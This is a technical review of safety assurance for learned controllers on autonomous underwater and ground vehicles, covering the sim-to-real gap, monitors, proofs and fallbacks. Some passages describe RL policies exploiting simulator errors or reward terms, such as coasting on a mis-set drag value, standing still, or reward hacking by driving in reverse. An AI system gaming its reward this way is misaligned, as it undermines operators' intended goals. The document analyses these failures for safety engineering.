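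Early in training a policy acts almost at random, so training on a real vehicle would be slow, expensive and dangerous. Salvi and Krovi (2025), in *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation*, used 20 million steps to train a wheeled robot to follow a lane of cones. At 20 camera images per second, that would take more than 11 days of continuous driving. Tunçay and colleagues ran up to 4,096 simulated AUVs at once and finished training in under two minutes.

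The drawback of training in simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a vehicle behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world. A good training curve does not reveal this gap. Salvi and Krovi's policies seemed to have stopped improving after five million training steps, but on the real robot they failed on sharp curves or kept stopping and starting. Only policies trained for at least 15 million steps drove steadily.

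### Forces under water

Most underwater simulators use some version of the same equation of motion, which Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, write as

$$M\dot\nu + C(\nu)\nu + D(\nu) + g(\eta) = \tau.$$

Here $\nu$ holds the vehicle's six speeds (three along its axes and three around them), $\dot\nu$ their rates of change, and $\eta$ its position and orientation.

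| Term | Meaning | How well engineers know it |
|---|---|---|
| $M\dot\nu$ | Inertia, including added mass | Mass well, added mass poorly |
| $C(\nu)\nu$ | Coriolis and centripetal forces, through which motion on one axis affects another | No better than $M$, from which it follows |
| $D(\nu)$ | Damping, mainly drag | Poorly, especially for combined motions |
| $g(\eta)$ | Restoring forces from weight and buoyancy | Well, until the payload changes |
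| $\tau$ | Thrust | Fairly well, apart from delays and weak response at low throttle |

Added mass arises because a vehicle that speeds up must also speed up the water around it. The BlueROV2 Heavy in Chin and colleagues' simulation has a mass of 11.5 kilograms, with an added mass of 5.5 kilograms for forward motion and 12.7 for sideways motion. Ignoring drag, a 10-newton push accelerates it by 0.59 metres per second squared forwards but only 0.41 sideways. A simulator without added mass would give 0.87 in both directions.

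Drag is harder to determine because it depends on all six speeds together. Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026), in *CORL-AUV*, calculated it by simulating the flow of water around their AUV. Ten thousand cases of motion without rotation took two days on 48 processors, and equally dense coverage of combined motions would have taken decades. Xu and colleagues note that these models carry over poorly between vehicles and sites because they depend strongly on a vehicle's shape, its speed and the conditions. The equation above also assumes still water. In a current, drag depends on speed relative to the water, which an AUV cannot get from a sensor that measures its speed over the seabed.

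### Slip and soil

On land, the uncertain forces act where the wheel meets the ground. A wheel that grips perfectly moves the vehicle forward one circumference per turn. On loose soil, the wheel pushes earth backwards and sinks in, so the vehicle travels less far than that. The shortfall depends on the soil, its moisture, the slope and the load, all of which can change within a few metres.

Skid-steered vehicles have a further difficulty because they have no steerable wheels and turn by driving the wheels on one side faster than those on the other, which drags all the wheels sideways across the ground. Salvi and Krovi measured how their robot, a Clearpath Husky, moved and chose an "effective" wheel radius and wheel spacing that reproduced the measurements, without modeling friction. This works while the load is even, the speed is nearly constant and the ground is familiar, but it may not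 work if the robot moves from gravel to wet grass.

### Exploiting a wrong parameter or a bad reward

Training finds whatever behaviour scores best in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's mistakes. For example, if an AUV has the BlueROV2's forward inertia, $m = 17$ kilograms, and its drag equals a coefficient $d$ times its speed, then it coasts a distance $mv/d$ before stopping when its thrusters are cut at speed $v$. If the simulator sets $d$ to 17 newtons per metre per second, an AUV moving at 0.5 metres per second coasts half a metre. A reward for arriving quickly with little thrust then favours cutting the thrusters half a metre before the target and letting drag stop the vehicle.

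If the true coefficient is 8.5, the AUV coasts one metre and overshoots by half a metre. That would use up all the control error allowed in the earlier argument for keeping two metres from a pipeline. The policy can detect the excess speed and may reverse the thrusters, but in training the AUV rarely moved so fast so close to its target.

A bad reward can cause trouble even in a perfect simulator. Salvi and Krovi's reward included one term for driving at a chosen speed and others for using little effort. When the chosen speed was only 0.15 metres per second, the simulated robot barely moved. They suggest that the policy could not reconcile the two aims. A simplified version with invented effort figures shows how this could happen. Let the reward per step be

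$$(1 - e)^2 + (1 - a)^2,$$

where $e$ is the speed error in metres per second and $a$ is the effort as a share of the maximum. Suppose that moving at all takes an effort of 0.1, plus 0.5 for each metre per second.

| Target speed | Reward for standing still | Reward for driving at target speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m/s | $0.85^2 + 1^2 = 1.72$ | $1^2 + 0.825^2 = 1.68$ |
| 0.75 m/s | $0.25^2 + 1^2 = 1.06$ | $1^2 + 0.525^2 = 1.28$ |

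At the low speed, the best policy is to stay still. In Salvi and Krovi's design, the reward for following the path would not prevent this. The target point advances only as far as the robot has travelled, so a stationary robot never falls behind it. A UGV that does not move is fairly harmless on a test track, but it is more dangerous on a haul road with a truck behind it.

### Ways to narrow the gap

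Domain randomisation changes the simulator's parameters from one episode to the next, so the policy can't rely on any single value. In *AquaOrbit*, Yao, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained an underwater robot to circle a marker while keeping it in view. Because engineers know added mass and drag poorly, the team multiplied each by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. They also varied the vehicle's balance, delayed the camera's measurements by three to five frames and sometimes hid the marker.

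The effect of randomisation depends on which conditions are varied. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a walking robot trained without randomisation fell in nine of ten real trials on a slope. A policy trained with varied friction and robot properties fell in some trials, and one trained with varied slopes learned to cross uneven terrain. Training with randomisation maximises the average reward over the simulated conditions, so a policy can score well and still fail in a rare but dangerous combination of them. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026), which concerns surface craft, recommends using measured values where they exist and keeping heavy randomisation for things that engineers cannot model, such as wind and waves. In *Learning to Dock*, Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues (2025) studied simulated docking with payloads that could fall outside the training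 range. Besides randomisation, they tried controllers that also receive a history of recent states, from which a policy could in principle infer that the vehicle has become heavier.

System identification means measuring the parameters on the real vehicle. Roche and colleagues drove their AUV up to speed, cut the thrusters and recorded how it slowed down, in 60 straight runs and 30 turns. In the coasting example above, the vehicle's speed would halve in 0.7 seconds with the simulator's drag and in 1.4 seconds with the true drag, so even a crude trial would expose the error. But the measurements cover only the motions tested. Roche and colleagues' trials were mostly slow and along one axis at a time. Above about 0.43 metres per second, the resulting model matched their flow calculations less closely than a crude box-shaped approximation did.

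They therefore built a third drag model by training two small networks on the flow calculations. These networks estimate drag 700,000 times faster than the calculations, which is fast enough to train a policy. The team then trained a policy with each drag model, randomising the vehicle's volume and balance to prepare for a payload, and tested the policies with an extra 0.907 kilograms fixed to the stern. In simulation, the policies based on the measured model and the flow model both kept nearly all of their reward. In a tank, the policy based on the flow model reached all 15 waypoints over five runs, while the one based on the measured model reached none. The box-shaped model's policy also reached none, but its reward had already dropped by nearly half in simulation.

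Roche and colleagues conclude that randomisation may not compensate for a wrong drag model. Their experiment supports this, but the range of randomisation may have affected the result. They varied the volume by 2 percent in training, which changes the buoyancy by about half a kilogram. The payload's weight was outside the range the policies had trained for, unless the payload itself displaced a good deal of water. A wider range might have let the other two policies succeed, or it might have made all three worse.

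Engineers can also limit how much the learned part controls. In the arrangement that Xu and colleagues found typical, a conventional controller supplies the main command $u_c$ and the policy adds a correction, which designers can restrict to a range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$:

$$u = u_c + \mathrm{clip}(\pi(x), -\delta, \delta).$$

Suppose that $\delta$, the limit on the policy's correction, is 5 newtons and the conventional controller applies 25 newtons against each metre of error. A correction stuck at its limit would hold the AUV 0.2 metres off its path, however badly the policy had learned. The limit also prevents the policy from fully correcting any disturbance larger than 5 newtons.

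Simple limits on commands give weaker protection. Salvi and Krovi's policy could command speeds only between 0.1 and 1 metre per second, so it could not race, but it could not command a stop either. A vehicle that obeys its speed limit can still drive slowly into a wall. *Hierarchical Topology-Aware Planning and Control of Underwater Vehicle-Manipulator Systems in Confined Environments* (2026) reports that a learned controller cut the typical position error on a curved path from 0.34 to 0.07 metres compared with a simple conventional one. It nevertheless recommends adding a safety mechanism, such as a control barrier function, which ties the permitted action to the remaining margin. For an AUV that must stay two metres from a pipe, the rule might be

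$$\text{approach speed} \le 0.5\,(\text{distance} - 2).$$

At a distance of three metres the AUV may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, but at 2.2 metres its limit is 0.1 metres per second. The AUV stays within these limits whatever the policy outputs, provided that it measures the distance correctly and can brake as quickly as the limits require.

### Trials on real vehicles

Several teams have moved policies from a simulator to a real vehicle without further training. The largest of these vehicles is the two-ton Sabercat, which Wu, Song and colleagues drove off road near Pittsburgh using a policy that steers from camera images (*TADPO*, 2026).

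| Trial | Runs | Mean path error | Failures | Conventional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues: 16 kg robot, indoor pond | 35 | 0.13 to 0.16 m | 6 runs | In simulation only |
| Roche and colleagues: 26 kg AUV, calm bay | 5, of three segments each | Median 19% lower than with box-shaped drag model | None reported | None |
| Wu and colleagues: 2-ton UGV, 800 m course | Not stated | 0.45 m | None | In simulation only |
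| Wu and colleagues: same UGV, 120 m with barrels | 12 | 1.50 m | 29% of course not completed, on average | In simulation only |
| Salvi and Krovi: Husky, 140 m of cones | Apparently 1 per setting | 0.73 m | Only when images came once per second | On the robot |

In Yao and colleagues' pond tests, the robot's path errors were close to those in simulation, although the pond was only 1.8 metres deep and its walls and floor caused problems. Three of the six failures happened at the lowest point of the path, where contact with the floor made the robot pitch abruptly and lose sight of the marker. In another failure the marker approached too quickly, and in one more the marker fell off its mount. The path errors were measured by the robot's own sensors, with no independent check.

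Roche and colleagues' sea trial is the only test in the table that took place in open water. It compared drag models with each other, so it does not show whether a conventional controller would have done better. The 15 segments came from five runs in the same bay, with a slight current nearly parallel to two sides of the course, so they provide little evidence about rougher water.

Wu and colleagues trained their policy to drive a simulated car, yet it completed the long course on a skid-steered vehicle at an average of 3.4 metres per second, which is impressive. The results with obstacles are less impressive. The path error is higher partly because the vehicle had to swerve around the barrels, but an average completion of 71 percent means that many runs ended early. Wu and colleagues describe this as a high percentage of obstacle avoidance and do not report how many runs ended in a collision,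 which a safety assessment would need.

In Salvi and Krovi's tests, the robot's mean path error was 0.086 metres in simulation and 0.73 metres in reality. The lane was about 1.5 metres wide, so an error of 0.73 metres to one side would put the robot's centre almost on the line of cones. Some of the error may be along the path rather than sideways, because friction missing from the simulator made the real robot travel less far than expected. Aiming slightly further ahead during training reduced the real error to 0.48 metres but increased the simulated error. The baseline error was 0.99 metres in a separate series of tests, so differences of a few tenths of a metre between single runs may be due to chance.

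Conventional controllers did well in several comparisons. In Yao and colleagues' second simulator, a PID controller, which responds to the size, duration and rate of change of the error, followed a path around a stationary marker more closely than the learned policy (an error of 0.100 metres against 0.125). The policy kept the marker better centred and coped better when the marker moved. Chin and colleagues compared five learning methods with six conventional controllers at following a simulated pipeline. The best results came from two of the learned policies and a conventional controller that uses the equation of motion to cancel the forces on the vehicle. All the controllers benefited from the exact equation that governed the test, so the comparison does not test the sim-to-real gap.

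Wu and colleagues compared their policy with model predictive control, which tries out many candidate plans in a model, as AlphaTruck's planner does. On mixed terrain in simulation, the policy reached the goal on 67 percent of routes, against 27 percent for the conventional methods when they had to calculate in real time. When the simulator paused to let the conventional methods finish their calculations, they reached the goal on 87 percent. The learned policy's advantage was therefore that it calculated faster, and faster computers could reduce that advantage. Tunçay and colleagues report that their policies outperformed model predictive control on a real AUV.

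Salvi and Krovi tested pure pursuit, which steers towards a point further along the path, on the same robot as their learned policy. Removing some of the cones changed the path error by about 0.45 metres for both controllers. Blurring the images changed it by 0.32 metres for pure pursuit and 1.03 metres for the learned policy. In simulation with clear images, the learned policy had been far more accurate than pure pursuit. A fair comparison also requires a well-tuned baseline. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pure pursuit weaved from side to side and the learned controller did not, but nobody had tuned either on the real robot.

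### Enclosing every reachable state

Any number of trials leaves some starting positions and disturbances untested. Reachability analysis tries to cover them all by calculating with sets of states. It starts from a set $R_0$ that contains every permitted starting state. At each step it calculates a new set that contains every state the vehicle could reach next:

$$R_{k+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, h(y)) : x \in R_k,\ y \in G(x) \,\}.$$

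$G(x)$ is the set of sensor readings that the vehicle might receive in state $x$, $h$ is the neural controller, and $f$ is the model of the vehicle. A neural network consists of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, so a program can pass a range of inputs through it, layer by layer, and obtain a range that is certain to contain every output. If none of the computed sets of vehicle states includes an unsafe state, the controller is safe for every case in the model.

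As an invented example, suppose an AUV should stay three metres from a pipe and must never come within two. Every second, the controller corrects half of the distance error it measures. The measurement may be wrong by 0.2 metres, and the current may move the AUV by 0.1 metres. If the true error is at most $r$ now, then a second later it is at most

$$0.5r + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5r + 0.2.$$

Starting from 0.2 metres, the bound grows to 0.3, then 0.35, and never exceeds 0.4, so the AUV always stays at least 2.6 metres from the pipe. If the current can instead move the AUV by up to 0.5 metres per second, the bound rises towards 1.2 metres, and the AUV could come within 1.8 metres of the pipe. The original proof is correct, but it applies only to a weaker current.

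Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, group the assumptions behind such proofs into three kinds: the vehicle starts in one of the permitted states, the equations describe its motion, and its sensor errors stay within the stated limits. If any of these assumptions fails, the vehicle may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so. This is a serious limitation for a learned controller, because the same errors in modelling added mass and drag that mislead a policy in training can enter the proof through $f$.

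Engineers can widen the assumptions, for example by allowing any drag coefficient between half and twice the estimate. The sets then grow faster, and because they are always somewhat larger than necessary, they may soon include unsafe states that the vehicle could never reach. To deal with this, Ruchkin and colleagues divided the possible starting states and model parameters into small blocks, checked each separately, and kept those for which the proof succeeded. One of their two test cases was an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. They started with models that had few variables and extended them only as far as the proof still worked. They also proposed estimating during operation how likely the assumptions are to hold.

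### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

Trials and proofs have to form part of a safety argument for the whole vehicle. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* presents AMLAS-RL, which adapts the AMLAS method to reinforcement learning. AMLAS was written for components that learn from fixed datasets. Both methods have six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and if one fails, the team may have to return to an earlier stage.

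The biggest change is in the data stage. A policy generates its own data by acting, so the team writes plans for training, internal testing and independent verification instead of collecting datasets. The data requirements become requirements for the simulator, which must reproduce the vehicle's motion accurately, cover the operating environment and supply the same kinds of sensor readings as the real vehicle. The training plan must also make the policy explore enough different situations. The developers do not see the verification plan, so they cannot train the policy to pass it.

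The example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo. The team required the vehicle to have at least a 60 percent probability of reaching the goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in the zones, and collide on no more than 10 percent of missions. The vehicle receives a reward for progress towards the goal, a small penalty for entering a zone, and a penalty 100 times larger for a collision.

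| Test | Missions | Reached goal | Average steps in zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random start | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, start near obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in tests from random starting points but missed two in a deliberately difficult test that started it near the obstacle. The verifiers also built a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 further missions, and its results met all three requirements. The paper advises returning to the data stage to revise the plans.

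Even the requirements counted as met may not have been. With 1,000 missions, a result of 60.2 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 57 to 63 percent, and an average of 15.9 steps in the zones does not show that every mission stayed below 20. The printed formulas also contain two errors. The penalties have the wrong sign, so a collision would earn a reward, and the formal versions of the requirements swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The results indicate that the software itself was correct, but in a real project an independent reviewer would need to catch such errors before anyone relied on the argument.

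The paper discusses the deployment stage but does not carry it out. It suggests recording the sequence of actions that leads to each failure, and overriding the policy with a predefined safe action if necessary. The team would also look for reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward through unintended behaviour. For example, the vehicle might learn to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its cargo.

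The example assumes that the simulator represents the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so it does not have to address a sim-to-real gap. The team planned to train a robot such as the Husky in simulation and then demonstrate it physically. Salvi and Krovi's path error grew more than eightfold on this type of robot.

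## Runtime monitors and fallback behaviour

A reachability proof about a learned controller is valid only while its assumptions hold, and a policy that did well in a simulator may still fail on the vehicle. Engineers can therefore add a runtime monitor, which is software that checks during operation whether a learned component is working correctly or whether an assumption behind its approval still holds. When the monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping or surfacing.

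### Overruling the learned controller

The classic design, Simplex, combines a main controller that has not been fully verified, a simple safe controller that has, and a monitor that transfers control from the first to the second. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the main one. A learned controller might follow a pipe through a changing current, while the safe controller can only back away from the pipe. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) notes that Simplex works whether the main controller is a neural network, conventional software or a person. It also describes an alternative to switching, in which a filter changes an unsafe command just enough to make it safe. The rule that ties an AUV's approach speed to its distance from the pipe could act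 as such a filter.

The monitor must raise the alarm early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose an AUV has to stay at least $d_{\min}$ from a pipe and is closing on it at speed $v$. If $t$ is the total delay between the measurement and the response of the thrusters, and $a$ is the braking deceleration, the monitor has to trigger at a distance of

$$d = d_{\min} + vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a limit of two metres, a closing speed of 0.5 metres per second, a delay of one second and braking at 0.1 metres per second squared, the distance is $2 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3.75$ metres. An AUV that follows the pipe at three metres could not stop in time if it turned towards the pipe at that speed. At that distance, the monitor can allow a closing speed of only about 0.35 metres per second.

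More elaborate monitors use a model to predict the vehicle's next states and switch to fallback behaviour if a predicted state is unsafe, as in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026). If the model overestimates the braking force, the switch will come too late.

### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What it reads | What triggers it | What it can miss |
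|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Distance, depth or speed | A value crosses a threshold | An obstacle the sensor did not register |
| Unfamiliar input | One image or echo | A score higher than in normal operation | A familiar-looking input that the network gets wrong |
| Statistical comparison | Recent inputs and training data | The two distributions differ | A rare dangerous input among ordinary ones |
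| Proof assumption | Estimated position, motion and sensor errors | The assumption probably no longer holds | A danger outside the model used in the proof |

A limit is the easiest kind of runtime monitor to check because an engineer can read the rule and test it on both sides of the threshold. It is no more reliable than the measurement it uses.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs scores how unusual each input is, for example by measuring how much several networks disagree. Engineers can set the alarm threshold using data from successful runs. If they score 199 such runs and use the tenth-highest score as the threshold, a new successful run has at most a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm, as long as conditions stay the same. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that this kind of calibration limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the monitor detects failures. A monitor that scored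 runs at random would meet the same 5 percent limit but catch only about 5 percent of failures.

Unfamiliar inputs are not always difficult. Wille and colleagues' detectors did better on rare blue-tinted images than on those with natural colours, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs might have stopped the vehicle in the water where its detector worked best.

The third kind of monitor tests whether live data and training data come from the same distribution. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called SafeML to a network that reads traffic signs for a simulated convoy. SafeML calculates the Wasserstein distance, the average amount that values in one distribution have to move to turn it into the other. If an image has the same spread of brightness as the training data but is 20 levels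 darker throughout, the distance is 20. SafeML then uses random resampling to estimate how often a distance that large would arise by chance. If that probability is below 1 percent for any of the three colour channels, the monitor marks the image as unreliable and the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

With a 1 percent threshold on each of three channels, the chance of a false alarm is up to 3 percent per check, or about 100 false alarms an hour at one check per second. Comparing larger batches of images reduces the effect of chance, but each batch takes longer to collect. An AUV that travels at one metre per second and takes two images per second covers 50 metres while collecting a batch of 100.

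### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the fourth kind of monitor on a problem from the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. An underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline with a side-looking sonar and counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. The team used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to steer the vehicle. Every two seconds, the network receives the estimated heading and the range to the pipe and chooses a turn.

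Each run began 12 to 22 metres from the pipe, with the vehicle heading towards it at an angle of 5 to 25 degrees. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023), which uses a version of the same problem, fixes the speed at 0.4855 metres per second. At that speed, a vehicle that started 12 metres away at 25 degrees and didn't turn would cross the 10-metre line in just under ten seconds, which is enough time for the network to issue about five commands.

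The safety proof needed two assumptions, each with its own monitor:

- **The vehicle is in a position and heading for which the proof succeeded.** The monitor keeps many weighted guesses about the vehicle's state, updates them with each measurement, and reports the share of the weight that lies in the proven region.
- **The vehicle and its sensors behave as the model predicts.** The monitor compares the last four observations with the model, allowing for a limited error in the measured heading during turns.

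Some starting positions violated the first assumption. To violate the second, the team gave each run a 33 percent chance of a stuck fin, which would limit the turning rate. The vehicle stayed safe in only 6 percent of cases in which at least one assumption failed, which showed that the assumptions were relevant to safety.

The simplest way to combine the two confidences is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The team recorded 194 runs and made one prediction per second for the first 20 seconds of each, for a total of 3,880. For each of 20 random splits, they tuned the monitors on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a moment from a safe run received higher confidence than one from an unsafe run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For worst overconfidence, predictions are grouped into ten bands by confidence,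 and the table gives the largest amount by which a band's average confidence exceeded its actual share of safe outcomes.

| Monitor | Ranking score | Average calibration error | Worst overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading only | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Model only | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Product squared | 0.82 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
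| Bayesian combination | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The two monitors' combined confidence predicted safety fairly well, but multiplying their confidences barely improved the ranking over the position monitor alone. Multiplying reduced overconfidence more clearly, although the reduction varied a lot between splits. The Bayesian combination ranked outcomes best, but it needs data that record both monitors and both assumptions together. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence on average but more than doubled the calibration error, so a vehicle using it would often abandon safe missions.

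The "real" vehicle in this study was a high-fidelity simulator, and the proof used a simpler model of it. The 20 predictions from each run share the same start and fin, so the evidence is closer to 194 independent cases than to 3,880. No alarm triggered a fallback, so the study did not test whether the warnings came early enough to save the vehicle. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidence as an early warning and not as the final test of safety.

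### The Last Response Engine

The Last Response Engine (LRE) is a safety controller from the British software company D-RisQ. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe its use on an AUV that does maintenance work in an enclosed pond. The main hazards are collisions and splashes, which could endanger workers and equipment around the pond. The operator, either a person or navigation software, sends requests to the LRE, and the autopilot takes instructions only from the LRE.

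The LRE keeps a register of obstacles from sensor readings and repeatedly calculates which is closest. It has four modes. In operator mode it passes commands through unchanged. In main mode the AUV runs autonomously at full speed, one metre per second. Near an obstacle, high-caution mode cuts the speed to 0.1 metres per second, and if a collision threatens, avoidance mode steers the AUV away. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) lists the conditions for moving from operator mode to main mode: the operator has requested it, the AUV is moving at less than 0.1 metres per second, the nearest fixed obstacle is more than 0.3 metres away, the nearest moving obstacle is more than 7.5 metres away, and the AUV is outside the exclusion zones.

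*Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles* (Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) describes an earlier design for a surface boat, the C-Worker 5. The design triggered avoidance based on whether the boat was heading for the obstacle and on its braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. In simulation, with a target speed of four metres per second, avoidance began about 13 metres from the obstacle. The model left out wind, drag and moving obstacles, and did not specify the avoidance manoeuvre.

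Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* that the AUV's LRE cannot deadlock, meaning that its model can never reach a state from which no further step is possible. They checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, because their usual model checker, which explores a model's states one after another, could not handle the LRE's real-number parameters.

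This proof matters because the autopilot takes commands only from the LRE, so a frozen LRE would leave the AUV without new ones. The proof covers every state of the model, which testing could not do. It does not establish that the LRE slows down soon enough, since a controller that always ordered full speed ahead would also be free from deadlock. Nor does it establish that the sensors find every obstacle, that the autopilot carries out its commands, or that the finished software matches the model. Wei and colleagues place the sensors and the autopilot in separate parts of the safety argument and leave the validation of the model to be developed.

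Checks on a simplified model can miss wrong numbers too. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* replaces conditions such as "more than 7.5 metres" with true-or-false variables so that a model checker can handle them. The check would still pass if someone had typed 0.75 instead of 7.5. *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi, O'Halloran and colleagues, 2020) addresses a related risk by building physical units into the proof system, which should help prevent engineers from confusing metres with millimetres.

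### Behaviour trees as a mission layer

The LRE overrides individual movements, but a vehicle also needs rules for when to search, inspect or abandon the mission. A behaviour tree organises these rules as a hierarchy, which the software works through from the top at regular intervals. Each node at the end of a branch checks a condition or performs an action, and reports success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops at the first one that does not succeed. A selector node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running, so engineers can put the preferred action first and fallbacks after it.

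*Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Aubard, Quijano and colleagues, 2024) presents a behaviour tree for an AUV with a learned pipe detector. The AUV searches for the pipe with side-scan sonar, tracks it, and then returns along it with a camera. If a separate branch detects a low battery or a restricted zone, the AUV surfaces and ends the mission.

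Because the tree has a limited number of states, a model checker can examine every possible sequence of them. Engineers write the requirements in temporal logic, where $G$ means "at all times" and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies":

$$G(\text{battery low} \Rightarrow \text{station-keeping active}).$$

If some sequence breaks the rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample. But the result is useful only if the rule is written correctly. Aubard and colleagues printed three further rules for an AUV that is neither surfacing nor keeping station. The first requires it to be searching, the second to be tracking and the third to be moving to a waypoint. They presumably meant that it should be doing one of the three. An AUV could satisfy all three rules as printed only by never starting its mission.

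The tree also represents the detector as a variable that records whether the pipe is lost. If the network mistakes a ridge of sand for the pipe, the AUV can follow the ridge without breaking any rule. Aubard and colleagues ran the vehicle only in a simulated copy of a Portuguese marina.

In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024) put the monitors inside the behaviour tree and checked both together. Their simulated drone normally moves two squares at a time on a grid and slows to one when a monitor raises an alarm. The model checker confirmed that the drone never hit an obstacle with both monitors in place. It found a crash without the collision monitor and an endless loop without the monitor for sudden reversals. Proving that the drone would always reach its goal was much harder, taking about 25 minutes on a nine-by-nine grid,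 and the team did not complete the proof for any other grid. They also found that another tool's reversal monitor reported violations one step late, a delay that the trigger distance should account for.

### No fallback is safe everywhere

In open water, surfacing is a natural response for an AUV because it lets the vehicle regain satellite positioning and radio contact. Under the Dotson Ice Shelf, surfacing would have driven the AUV Ran against hundreds of metres of ice. Beneath a ship, it could bring an AUV into the hull or propellers. In Wei and colleagues' pond, the water just below the surface is an exclusion zone because of the splash hazard, so surfacing would also be dangerous.

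Stopping has similar limits. A UGV that stops on a haul road may block the trucks behind it, and an evacuation robot that stops under fire leaves its passenger exposed. An AUV that cuts its thrusters in a current of 0.5 metres per second drifts 30 metres in a minute, perhaps into the structure it was inspecting. Holding position avoids the drift but uses battery power and requires a working position estimate.

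A vehicle whose fallback is to wait for an operator needs a communication link. It may have none under ice or beyond radio range, and an acoustic link to a deep vehicle is slow. If the vehicle cannot wait safely for an answer, it needs another fallback in the meantime.

The trigger also depends on the fallback. Suppose an AUV with a range of 60 kilometres travels straight in under an ice shelf, and its fallback is to return to open water with a 20 percent reserve. It has to turn back at distance $d$, where

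$$60 - d = 1.2d,$$

or after about 27 kilometres. An alarm at 20 percent battery would come after 48 kilometres, with only 12 kilometres of range left. *Who Improves the Robot?* makes the general point that backup control requires a state from which the vehicle can still recover. It recommends rechecking detection errors, delays and the feasibility of recovery together whenever engineers change the policy, the monitor or the backup controller.

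### Missed alarms and false alarms

A lower alarm threshold catches more errors but interrupts safe operation more often. In the invented pipeline example, the classifier mislabels the pipe on 4 of every 1,000 approaches. Suppose one in ten uncaught errors causes the vehicle to hit the pipe. Suppose also that the fallback is to surface, and that the vehicle collides with a boat once in every 1,000 times it does so.

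| Setting | Errors caught | False alarms on good approaches | Errors missed per 1,000 approaches | Alarms per 1,000 approaches | Expected accidents per 1,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| High threshold | 60% | 0.5% | 1.6 | 7 | 0.17 |
| Medium threshold | 90% | 5% | 0.4 | 53 | 0.09 |
| Low threshold | 99% | 20% | 0.04 | 203 | 0.21 |

If a strike on the pipe and a collision with a boat count equally, the medium threshold is best. The low threshold misses almost no errors but makes the AUV surface so often that it causes more accidents than the high threshold. Even at the medium threshold, only about one alarm in 15 is genuine because errors are rare, so an operator may start to ignore the alarms.

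The answer changes if the fallback is safer. If the AUV could back away from the pipe with one accident in 100,000 attempts, the low threshold would reduce the total to about 0.006 accidents per 1,000 approaches. A better fallback may therefore improve safety more than a better monitor. The vehicle would still interrupt one approach in five, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cautions that frequent unnecessary stopping does not solve the conflict between safety and usefulness. It recommends reporting delays, false alarms and successful recoveries as well as completed tasks.

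The number of interventions alone is a poor measure of safety. Moving from the low threshold to the high one would reduce alarms from 203 to 7 per 1,000 approaches but increase missed errors fortyfold.

### Monitors that share a faulty sensor

The LRE can avoid only the obstacles in its register. If the sonar gets no echo from a silted pipe, the pipe never enters the register, and the LRE may keep the AUV at full speed. It would still be following its rules, and its deadlock proof would still hold. In the fault tree for the pipeline AUV, this is the case in which the alarm always fails when the classifier does, so the monitor adds no protection.

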